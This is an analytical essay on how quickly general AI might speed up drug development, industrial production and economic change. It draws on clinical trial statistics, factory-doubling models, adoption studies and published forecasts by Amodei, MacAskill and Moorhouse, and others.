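AI would help much more if the drugs it found failed less often. The most widely cited figures on this come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 analyzed drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 75 such drugs had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 with a Phase 1 result, 21 (88%) succeeded. Only ten had a Phase 2 result, and four of them succeeded.

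Among all drug programs from 2011 to 2020, 52% passed Phase 1 and 29% passed Phase 2. The samples of AI drugs are small. Their 21 successes out of 24 in Phase 1 are compatible with a true success rate of about 68% to 97%, and their four out of ten in Phase 2 with a rate of 12% to 74%. So their advantage in Phase 1 is probably not due to chance, but their true success rate in Phase 2 could be above, at or below average.

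PitchBook and ProMarket describe the same 40% success rate in opposite ways because they compare it with different baselines. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a data firm, considers it an improvement on an industry average of 29%. ProMarket describes it as a fall back to the industry's ordinary rate of about 40%. The two baselines follow different counting rules, and ten drugs are too few to show which description is right.

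More recent Phase 1 data are consistent with this. IQVIA (2026) compared AI-enabled programs at small companies with other programs at similar companies, and found that 75% of the AI-enabled ones passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period. IQVIA calls this a "tantalizing" benefit in one segment of the industry. In the same report, the time from the start of trials to the end of development had risen to match its longest in a decade. The AI-enabled programs were too few, and not far enough along, to affect that figure.

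The better record in Phase 1 may reflect what that phase tests. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule itself, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI may be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body without yet improving the understanding of disease. PitchBook suggests that better choice of targets explains the Phase 1 record instead, but that should improve Phase 2 results even more.

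Andreas Bender, who studies computing in drug discovery, and his colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports their view that most AI programs work on familiar diseases with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Jayatunga's sample also includes old drugs for which AI had found new uses. People had already tolerated many of these drugs, so their passing Phase 1 is little evidence of AI's abilities.

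The label "AI-discovered" is also loose. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that it covers both drugs for which AI did one early step and drugs for which it did nearly everything, and that many of the outcomes come from company announcements. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is a borderline case because its developers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how a molecule binds. It succeeded in Phase 3 in 2025, so if it counts, an AI-discovered drug has passed the last test before approval. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) finds that as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

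Passing Phase 1 does not guarantee further progress, either. Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma found DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in less than a year. They dropped it after Phase 1 although it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists other disappointments, such as Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited benefit in patients. If AI makes molecules safer without making the theories behind them more accurate, more drugs will reach Phase 2 and fail there, after companies have spent more money and enrolled more patients.

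### Faster design or fewer failures

In 2021 Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano asked which improvements would be most valuable to a drug project. They took the cost model that Steven Paul's group at Eli Lilly had published and made each stage 20% faster, cheaper or less likely to fail. Reducing failures in clinical trials increased the project's value several times more than saving time or money at any stage. They argued that most work on AI nevertheless aimed to make early research faster.

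Their measure was financial. The same comparison is possible for drugs and years, using the averages for 2011 to 2020 and the Lilly estimate of 5.5 years for the work before human trials:

| Stage | Time saved if it is 20% shorter | Extra approvals if 20% fewer drugs fail there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before human trials | 13 months | not known |
| Phase 1 | 6 months | 18% |
| Phase 2 | 9 months | 49% |
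| Phase 3 | 8 months | 14% |
| Regulatory review | 3 months | 2% |

Phase 2 has the largest figure in the right-hand column because so many drugs fail there. If 71% fail, preventing a fifth of those failures raises the success rate from 29% to about 43%, so about 50% more drugs reach approval. Preventing a fifth of failures at every stage would roughly double approvals. Making every stage 20% shorter would bring each successful drug to patients about three years sooner but would not increase the number of successful drugs.

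For someone waiting for the first cure for a disease, shorter trials and fewer failures are closer in value, though fewer failures still help more. A company that tests candidates one after another in Phase 2 needs about 12.4 years on average to find one that works. Shortening each trial by 20% reduces this to 9.9 years, and removing a fifth of the failures reduces it to 8.3. Faster molecule design alone does neither, so it changes only the years before the first trial.

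AI can still reduce failures indirectly by speeding up design. A company that needs one year instead of four to get a molecule can more readily try a target that seems unlikely to work, and will have a second molecule ready sooner if the first has a side effect. Ten Phase 2 results are too few to show whether this is happening.

### More candidates for the same trials

Between January and late August 2026, Insilico Medicine chose nine new drug candidates, a company record. If many companies do the same, the number of drugs ready for testing could grow much faster than the number of trials that hospitals can run.

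Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this argument for science in general in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They write that AI reduces the cost of a new hypothesis to almost nothing, but the cost of testing it stays much the same unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. Without that investment, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". Materials science already has this problem, since software can predict millions of new crystals but chemists have to make each one to find out whether it exists and what it does. Tomašev and colleagues expect fields where a computer can check the answer to advance much faster than the others.

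The number of people willing and able to join trials limits how quickly researchers can test drugs. If the 47 hospitals testing rentosertib need 19 months to enroll 320 patients, they would need almost 16 years to fill separate trials of that size for ten drugs. A joint trial would be faster because all ten drugs could share one placebo group. If half the patients in each separate trial would have received the placebo, the joint trial would need 1,760 patients instead of 3,200, and enrollment would take just under nine years.

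That is still a long time, but it assumes that the same 47 hospitals do all the work at the same pace. Millions of people have this lung disease, but trials are short of participating hospitals, staff, and patients who hear about them and agree to join. Money and better organization can increase all three, as they did in Britain's RECOVERY trial. Tomašev and colleagues accept that AI could improve recruitment, but they expect limited gains because some people distrust researchers or live too far from a research center.

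They also worry that AI will make the shortage worse by personalizing medicine, because a trial of a treatment that suits only a narrow group has fewer patients to choose from. This concern is only partly justified. Suppose a drug helps one patient in five and does nothing for the rest. In a trial that takes everyone, the average benefit is only a fifth as large. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average benefit, so this trial needs 25 times as many patients as one restricted to those who respond. For the restricted trial, researchers would have to examine five people to find each suitable patient, but they would still examine only a fifth as many people in total. Personalized drugs strain the supply of patients when each small group needs its own drug and its own full trial, as the FDA recognized in its draft rules for gene editors.

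A surplus of drug candidates would help even if the number of trials never changed, provided that companies could tell which candidates were better. Suppose a company can test 100 drugs a year and AI gives it 300 to choose from. If its laboratory scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how well drugs work in people, the best-scoring 100 will on average be 0.44 standard deviations better than the whole group. If the scores are unrelated to how well drugs work in people, the extra 200 candidates would not help. Tomašev and colleagues also expect methods that rank ideas before an expensive test to become very valuable. But companies can improve such a ranking only by comparing its predictions with results in patients, and the pace of trials limits how quickly those results arrive.

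## Physical and social delays outside medicine

Most products reach buyers without anything like a clinical trial. A manufacturer can sell a new forklift once it meets the safety rules, and can start improving it right away. General AI might therefore change much of the economy sooner than it changes medicine. But factories take years to build, and people need time to change how they work.

### Factories that build factories

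A company can buy more machines today, but the supply of workers to run them is limited. If general AI could operate robots, machines could make more machines without more workers, and output would double repeatedly.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organization Forethought, expects AI to speed up physical production in three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year with roughly today's technology. In the last stage, machines built at the scale of molecules might double in number in days or weeks, as some living things do. This stage is the most speculative because nobody has built such machines.

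Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or ten years at a steady one doubling a year. If the pace doubled after every five doublings, it would take seven and a half years, and if it doubled after every one, about two. A reader objected that the range of one to five should depend on how intelligent the designers are. Perhaps it should, but even brilliant designers would have to run each generation of machines for a while to find out which parts wear out.

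Another reader pointed out that factories running on solar power can't grow faster than their energy supply. A typical solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even if the factories spent all their electricity on making more panels, their energy supply could double only about every eight months, unless somebody invented panels that took less energy to make.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates, from US government statistics, that an automated economy could double about once a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, used tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it owns. He calculated how fast these industries could expand if they made their own robot workers and put all their output into growth. Americans now consume about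 four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If the automated economy consumed half its output, it would double every 20 months.

The calculation is conservative in assuming 2017 production methods and no inventions, but generous in assuming that robots can do every job in these industries. Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also control a robot, and that the hardware is already good enough. He also thinks a few jobs that robots can't do would matter little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short, although extra workers would not shorten waiting time.

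The rate of one doubling a year applies to an economy that already consists of robots and automated factories. In Binder's model, which starts from today's economy, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Recent production growth lends the robot figure some support. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued for five years, they would make about 16 million a year. Few industries keep up such a pace once they are large, but Epoch AI's estimate assumes that humans run the expansion. Doubling electricity generation in four years would be slightly faster than the best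 modern precedent, China, which almost doubled its generation between 2002 and 2007. American generation hardly grew between 2007 and 2021.

### How long plants take to build now

The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its first plant in Japan took two years and eight months. TSMC blamed some of the Arizona delay on a shortage of skilled workers, which general AI and robots could relieve. They could do less to shorten the roughly three months an advanced chip spends in the plant, or the four weeks concrete normally takes to reach its rated strength.

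The time it takes to add power supply varies widely. A new reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about ten years, from the first concrete in 2013 to entering service in 2023. A solar farm can be built in about a year. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects finished in 2023 typically took almost five years from requesting a grid connection to operating. Most of that time was spent waiting in queues and getting permission. In 2024 the AI company xAI said it had set up a huge data center in Memphis in 122 days. It used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid, and residents objected to the pollution.

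A building time of three years does not rule out fast growth, because many plants can be under construction at once. Suppose that machines produce new machines worth 69% of their own value each year. If the new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in one year. If each takes *L* years to build and install, the stock grows more slowly, at a rate *g* given by:

*g* = 0.69 × e^(−*gL*)

The last term appears because the plants opening today are the ones that a smaller economy started *L* years ago. The formula gives these doubling times:

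| Time to build and install new capacity | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |

Binder's own estimate with construction delays is well under two years, which corresponds to about a year of building time in this simple version. If everything took as long to build as TSMC's plants, output would double about every two and a half years. That would still be far faster than any large economy has ever grown, but little would have changed after the first year.

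Binder's calculation doesn't measure how likely such growth is. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), liked the work but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion was possible. Binder expects regulation and slow adoption to delay the explosion, though he calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when general AI will arrive. That is reasonable when estimating the calendar year of the explosion. But if we count from the arrival of general AI, a few years of diffusion could be as long as the first doubling.

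### Speed limits on adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect diffusion to take much longer than that. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish invention (developing new AI methods and abilities), innovation (turning these into useful products) and diffusion. Each has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not bring equally fast change.

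Innovation is slow where developers can learn only from real use. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because it would have been unsafe to put large numbers of them on the road before they drove well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the strictest limits wherever mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, in order to make decisions about them, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

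Another of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. The case shows why hospitals have to test such tools, but not how long they would take to adopt one that worked.

Diffusion also requires people to reorganize their work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. At first, many factory owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. Narayanan also notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

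*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says its argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. For example, American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is well known. The paper acknowledges in a footnote, however, that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens adds that a gradual start would not prove that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

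### Going around slow adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. The project, which expects very rapid AI progress, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys asked different questions, and neither shows how often doctors changed a decision because of AI.

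A stronger version of this reply is that general AI wouldn't need existing organizations to adopt it, because AI workers, unlike electric motors, could start their own companies. An accounting firm with no human staff would have no old habits to change, and customers could hire it as they hire any other firm. Binder similarly says that the diffusion of AI workers would resemble the arrival of skilled laborers more than the spread of cars or trains. There are early signs of such firms. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds that American startups built around AI are 25% smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, though investors value them about as highly. But these valuations depend on what investors expect the firms to do later, and those expectations may be wrong.

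Narayanan and Kapoor's guide partly answers this argument, though it doesn't address it directly. They say that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that were not bottlenecks, while the bottlenecks persist because of regulation or other outside constraints. In a later post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they list the need to build products, change how organizations work and comply with regulation. A new firm can skip the reorganization, but it still has to develop a product and get permission to sell it.

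The founders of the rocket company SpaceX didn't wait for older companies to change, and it now launches far more rockets than any of them. But it still took years to develop. It started in 2002, reached orbit in 2008 after three failed launches, and first carried astronauts in 2020. New firms run by general AI would probably spread fastest in fields like accounting and design, where mistakes are easy to correct, and much more slowly in aviation or hospital care.

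Competition could weaken the legal limits. Binder argues that if one American state banned robots, factories would move to another, and that a country two years ahead in an economy that doubles every year would produce four times as much as its rival. Governments have sometimes resisted such pressure. Most European countries have grown almost no genetically modified crops since the 1990s, although farmers in the Americas grow them on a huge scale. But the economic advantage from those crops was much smaller than the fourfold lead in output that Binder describes.

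### More code, but few more releases

Software should be one of the easiest places for AI to show quick results, since programmers adopted it early and can test most code in minutes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which write and edit files while the programmer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return proposed changes.

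Public records and internal Microsoft data showed when each developer started using a tool. The researchers matched each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. They then measured how much each person's weekly output changed from its average over the previous 11 weeks. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after the developers started:

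| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases of finished software | +10% | +20% |

Commits rose by about 140% without autonomous agents, and by 180% with the agents' own commits included. Releases rose by 30%. The researchers could not measure how autonomous agents affected releases, so the 140% figure is the fairer comparison, and the gap is still large.

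People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and a packaging tool called Docker raised them by 23%, so busyness can explain only a small part of the 109%. The figures for releases are less certain because they cover only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before, the effect built up slowly, and a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one.

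Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a tighter bottleneck than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. General AI could by definition do the reviewing and deciding too, so this bottleneck need not last.

The time people need to find and try new products might cause a longer delay. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen, and a growing share of them have almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find the good ones. If the apps are poor, general AI could make better ones, but it could not give people more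 hours to try them.

Firms are adopting AI gradually. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%. This is not a forecast, because adoption often speeds up partway through. The figures also count a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. And they cover today's tools, which people have to learn to use, whereas a firm could give general AI a task much as it would a new employee.

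### Tests that run on computers

Mathematics has even less physical waiting than software. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant then checks every step. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a 400-year-old claim about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales wanted full certainty, so he led a project to write a formal version, which took until 2014. Nearly all of that time went into human work rather than running the final check. An AI that wrote formal proofs quickly could cut those years to days, and it could start another attempt as soon as a check failed.

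Binder notes that AI systems have already produced original proofs for long-standing open problems. People would still need time to understand large numbers of new theorems and decide which ones matter, but an AI could build on a checked proof immediately.

Much software can be tested and revised quickly, but only if a computer can simulate what the software controls. A program that sorts records can be tested a million times overnight. A program that drives a car has to deal with real pedestrians, and one that runs a bank's payments has to work with old systems that nobody fully documented. Heavy computing is also limited by the supply of chips and electricity. If AI researchers wanted ten times as many chips as the world could make, they would have to wait for new chip factories.

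### Which fields would change first

Fields with quick, cheap tests and few legal barriers are likely to change first. The order below is an inference from the delays described so far, and nobody has yet been able to test it:

| Field | How long a test takes | What would hold up wide change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and most software | Seconds to days | Computing power, people's attention |
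| Office work such as accounting and design | Days to months | Customers' trust, contracts, licenses |
| Chemistry, materials and cell biology | Hours to weeks | Laboratories and equipment |
| Manufacturing and power supply | Months to years | Construction, permits, grid connections |
| Medicines | Months to years, longer for aging | Patients, waiting time, safety rules |

Office work would change before laboratory science because it needs little new equipment, although its tests can take longer. The timing of change in different fields would also overlap. A chemist might discover a better battery material in the first months, but drivers would notice only after somebody had built a factory to produce it. AI could improve existing factories before new ones opened, for example by finding better schedules or diagnosing faults. A medicine for a disease that kills quickly could reach patients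 before a new nuclear plant opened.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI will change the economy slowly because adoption is slow, wrote in May 2026 that attackers can cause harm without going through the adoption process. A criminal who gets a program that breaks into computers can use it the same day, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator.

Defenders against cyberattacks have to wait for organizations to install security patches. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Many organizations had not installed it two months later, when a program called WannaCry used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, disrupting about a third of hospital trusts in England. General AI could find and patch such flaws faster than people do, but a hospital would still have to test each patch on equipment that patients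 depend on.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy, but he thinks dangers of this kind justify extraordinary government action, including limits on which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen defenses throughout society, since they expect rivals to match the best models within months. Their plan depends on thousands of organizations changing how they work, which they expect to be slow. Attacks that need a laboratory or a weapons factory would face some of the same physical delays as useful products, but a software-only attack could come years before the first new medicine.

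## Estimates of how long the transformation would take

Several writers have forecast the total time from the arrival of general AI to large changes in medicine or the economy, with estimates ranging from about a year to several decades. The estimates differ partly because the writers disagree about experiments and institutions, but also because they measure from different starting points to different outcomes.

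### Six forecasts compared

Amodei expects 5 to 10 years of powerful AI to bring as much progress in biology and medicine as human researchers would make in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". By the end of that period, he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, most cancers and most mental illness. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make this list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

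*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a broader forecast of a century of technological progress of every kind in less than ten years. That period starts when AI systems together do about as much research work as all human researchers.

The shortest gap appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the more hopeful of its two endings, people control a superintelligence in 2028, and by 2029 robots are common and doctors can cure many diseases. The scenario is a story its writers found plausible, not a calculation of how long trials take. They have since revised when they expect such AI to arrive.

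Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, simulates an economy in which more computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. The model has no single arrival date for general AI; growth speeds up as automation spreads, at a pace that depends on settings users can change. It doesn't include animal studies, clinical trials or drug approval, so it gives no date for any cure.

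Kapoor and Narayanan expect the transformative effects of AI to unfold "over decades", because products, organizations and laws adapt slowly. They don't count those decades from the arrival of general AI.

The sixth forecast comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. About 300 people answered in the latest round, in 2023. The medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, when a similar or smaller number of people answered.

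| Forecast | Start of the clock | Outcome | Years between | Main assumption about experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, hopeful ending | Superintelligence | Cures for many diseases, common robots | About 1 | A superintelligence can test and produce things very quickly |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine | 5 to 10 | Most big discoveries are independent, and a drug takes about a year |
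| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI research effort matches human effort | 100 years of technology | Under 10 | Slow experiments hold back some fields but not the average |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Much faster technological progress | 20% chance within 2, 80% within 30 | Left to each respondent |
| GATE | No single date | Faster economic growth | Depends on the settings | Does not include trials |
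| Kapoor and Narayanan | No single date | A transformed economy | Decades | People must learn from real use, at a safe pace |

This table excludes other well-known predictions, such as Hassabis's of a decade for curing all disease and Unutmaz's of 15 years for reversing aging. Those periods start on the day the prediction was made, so they include the time until general AI arrives.

The survey gives no median delay, but its two answers allow a rough estimate. If the chance rises evenly between the second year and the thirtieth, it reaches 50% after 16 years. If most of the rise comes early, so that each doubling of the time adds the same amount to the chance, it reaches 50% after about eight. The survey starts counting when machines can do every task better than people. Those machines must include robots that can run a laboratory, which general AI might still have to build. The respondents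 also know much more about AI than about clinical trials. They were divided on whether AI doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly right at 41% to 60%.

### How much thinking buys a century

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's supply of human researchers grows by at most about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model at a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. If AI research effort matched all human research effort one year, it would be about 25 times as large as human effort the next.

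*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not expect this pace to last, because companies will run short of electricity and chips. It calculates that AI research effort could still grow a hundred-billion-fold over a decade. If AI also improved its own software in a self-sustaining loop, which the paper considers about as likely as not, the growth could be a hundred thousand times larger. According to the paper's announcement, very rapid progress would be likely even if the growth in computing power stopped soon.

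A hundred-billion-fold increase in thinking could make progress much faster even with steeply diminishing returns. It amounts to eleven successive tenfold increases, and if each made progress only 25% faster, together they would still make it more than ten times faster.

But this margin doesn't help if waiting time limits the speedup. By Amdahl's law, a chain of projects can run ten times faster only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time today. The imaginary doctoral project narrowly meets this condition. It could run at most 12 times faster, so a century of such projects, one after another, would take at least 8.3 years. If each project involved nine months of waiting instead of three, the minimum would be 25 years. The eight biomedical researchers who described their own projects said that thinking made up 73% of the time. If AI sped up only that part, a century of their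 work would still take at least 27 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Their forecast could therefore be right on average even if medicine makes much less than a century's worth of progress in a decade.

They illustrate the forecast by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. The Manhattan Project would have dropped its first bomb three months after it began, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. They use the example to show how rushed decisions would be, but it also shows how hard it is to speed up construction. The first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, took about eleven months to build.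 At ten times the speed, the builders would have had five weeks, only slightly longer than concrete needs to reach full strength.

Institutions would fall behind too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare progress at ten times the current speed to ordinary progress in a world where people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also note that the FDA must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have helped delay Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. If technology moved ten times faster, it would advance as much in those 15 days as it does now in five months.

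### Amodei's calculation

Amodei's forecast for medicine is easier to check because he explains most of the steps. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as DNA sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Five to ten years would then bring 50 to 100 discoveries, as many as people would make in 50 to 100 years.

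He gives three reasons to think a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. A tiny number of researchers make them, and often the same people make several. Many, including CRISPR, could have come years earlier. Successful projects were often small efforts that nobody expected much from.

The second reason is the most convincing, since a discovery that was possible for 25 years before anyone made it clearly wasn't delayed by an unfinished experiment. The first is weaker, because a scientist who has made one famous discovery gets more money, better equipment and the best students, so a second success doesn't prove exceptional talent. The third suffers from a selection effect, because a list of successes leaves out the equally clever small projects that failed.

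Even if all three are right, the rest of progress may not speed up as much as major discoveries do. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at today's pace. Total progress is then 5.5 times faster, and 50 to 100 years of it take 9 to 18 years. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries.

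He also uses existing trends, which don't always support him. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He suggests that AI could reduce deaths by 95% or more. At 2% a year, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%.

### If discoveries depend on one another

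The tenfold speed-up also requires that most discoveries be independent, but some clearly depend on earlier ones. For example, researchers turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012, chemists used that tool to build base editors in 2016, and KJ Muldoon was treated with a base editor in 2025.

Suppose that 90 of a century's 100 discoveries are independent and the other ten form a chain that must be completed in order. If each discovery in the chain takes a year to make, test and turn into a working tool, the chain takes ten years, however many AIs work on it. If each takes two years, the chain takes twenty, though the other 90 discoveries may all arrive in the first two years. The longest chain determines when the last discovery arrives, but it has little effect on how many arrive early.

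This also explains why Amodei is very skeptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year but open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10, though both would require progress at least 100 times faster than today. To finish the chain of ten discoveries in one year, researchers would have just over five weeks for each, which is too short for many animal experiments. A thousand years of progress in ten would be easier only if the extra progress came mostly from discoveries made in parallel. If the longest chain also grew tenfold, to a hundred discoveries, researchers would again have just over five weeks for each.

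### If trials take five years

Each discovery must then be turned into a drug. Amodei assumes that each attempt takes about a year from start to finish, and that it takes "a few tries" before one succeeds. The table below shows the years from the arrival of general AI to a working treatment, taking "a few" to mean three and allowing one year per discovery.

| Discoveries needed in a row | Three one-year attempts in a row | Three five-year attempts in a row | Three five-year attempts at once |
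| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | 10 |

If each attempt at a drug takes one year, as Amodei assumes, every treatment arrives within his ten years, even after five discoveries in a row. No treatment arrives in that time if each attempt takes five years and the attempts run one after another. Five years is less than half of today's average for trials and regulatory review, so the figure is not pessimistic. Running the five-year attempts at the same time would deliver every treatment within ten years, but only if the developers can choose all three drugs beforehand.

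The length of the delay has just as large an effect on the number of treatments. If AI makes ten discoveries a year and each takes three more years to become a treatment, patients have about 70 new treatments after ten years. They have about 50 if each takes five more years, and none if each takes fifteen.

"A few tries" is also more optimistic than it sounds, because Amodei is assuming that AI will make drugs fail much less often. From 2011 to 2020, about 8% of drugs that entered human trials were eventually approved, and at that rate a developer would need 12 or 13 attempts on average. Amodei expects better animal and cell models to reduce failures, but there are too few Phase 2 results for AI-discovered drugs to confirm that failures will fall that much.

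Average estimates also obscure how much longer the hardest diseases could take. If one attempt in three succeeds, three attempts per disease produce a treatment for about 70% of diseases, and seven produce one for about 94%. If attempts run one after another and each lasts one year, reaching these levels takes three and seven years of trials. If each lasts five years, it takes 15 and 35 years, so treatments for most diseases could arrive two decades before treatments for nearly all of them.

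The calculation fits aging least well. In the earlier example, a drug that halved the pace of aging took about eight and a half years to show a benefit in 70-year-olds, so three attempts in a row would take more than 25 years.

### What the delay costs people alive today

Whether the delay is two years or twenty matters a great deal to anyone who might die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, offers a way to quantify this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people should launch superintelligence if they consider only the interests of those already alive, and compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

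In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. The figure is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch might instead kill everyone at once, it raises average remaining life as long as:

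(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

The model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has no delay after the launch. Death rates fall on the day superintelligence arrives, as if the treatments already existed. All the waiting times in the paper come before the launch, when people would work on making the AI safer. Bostrom discusses slow trials only for AI that falls just short of general AI. He writes that such AI probably would not reduce death rates quickly, because treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach the whole world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would also have to go through both steps.

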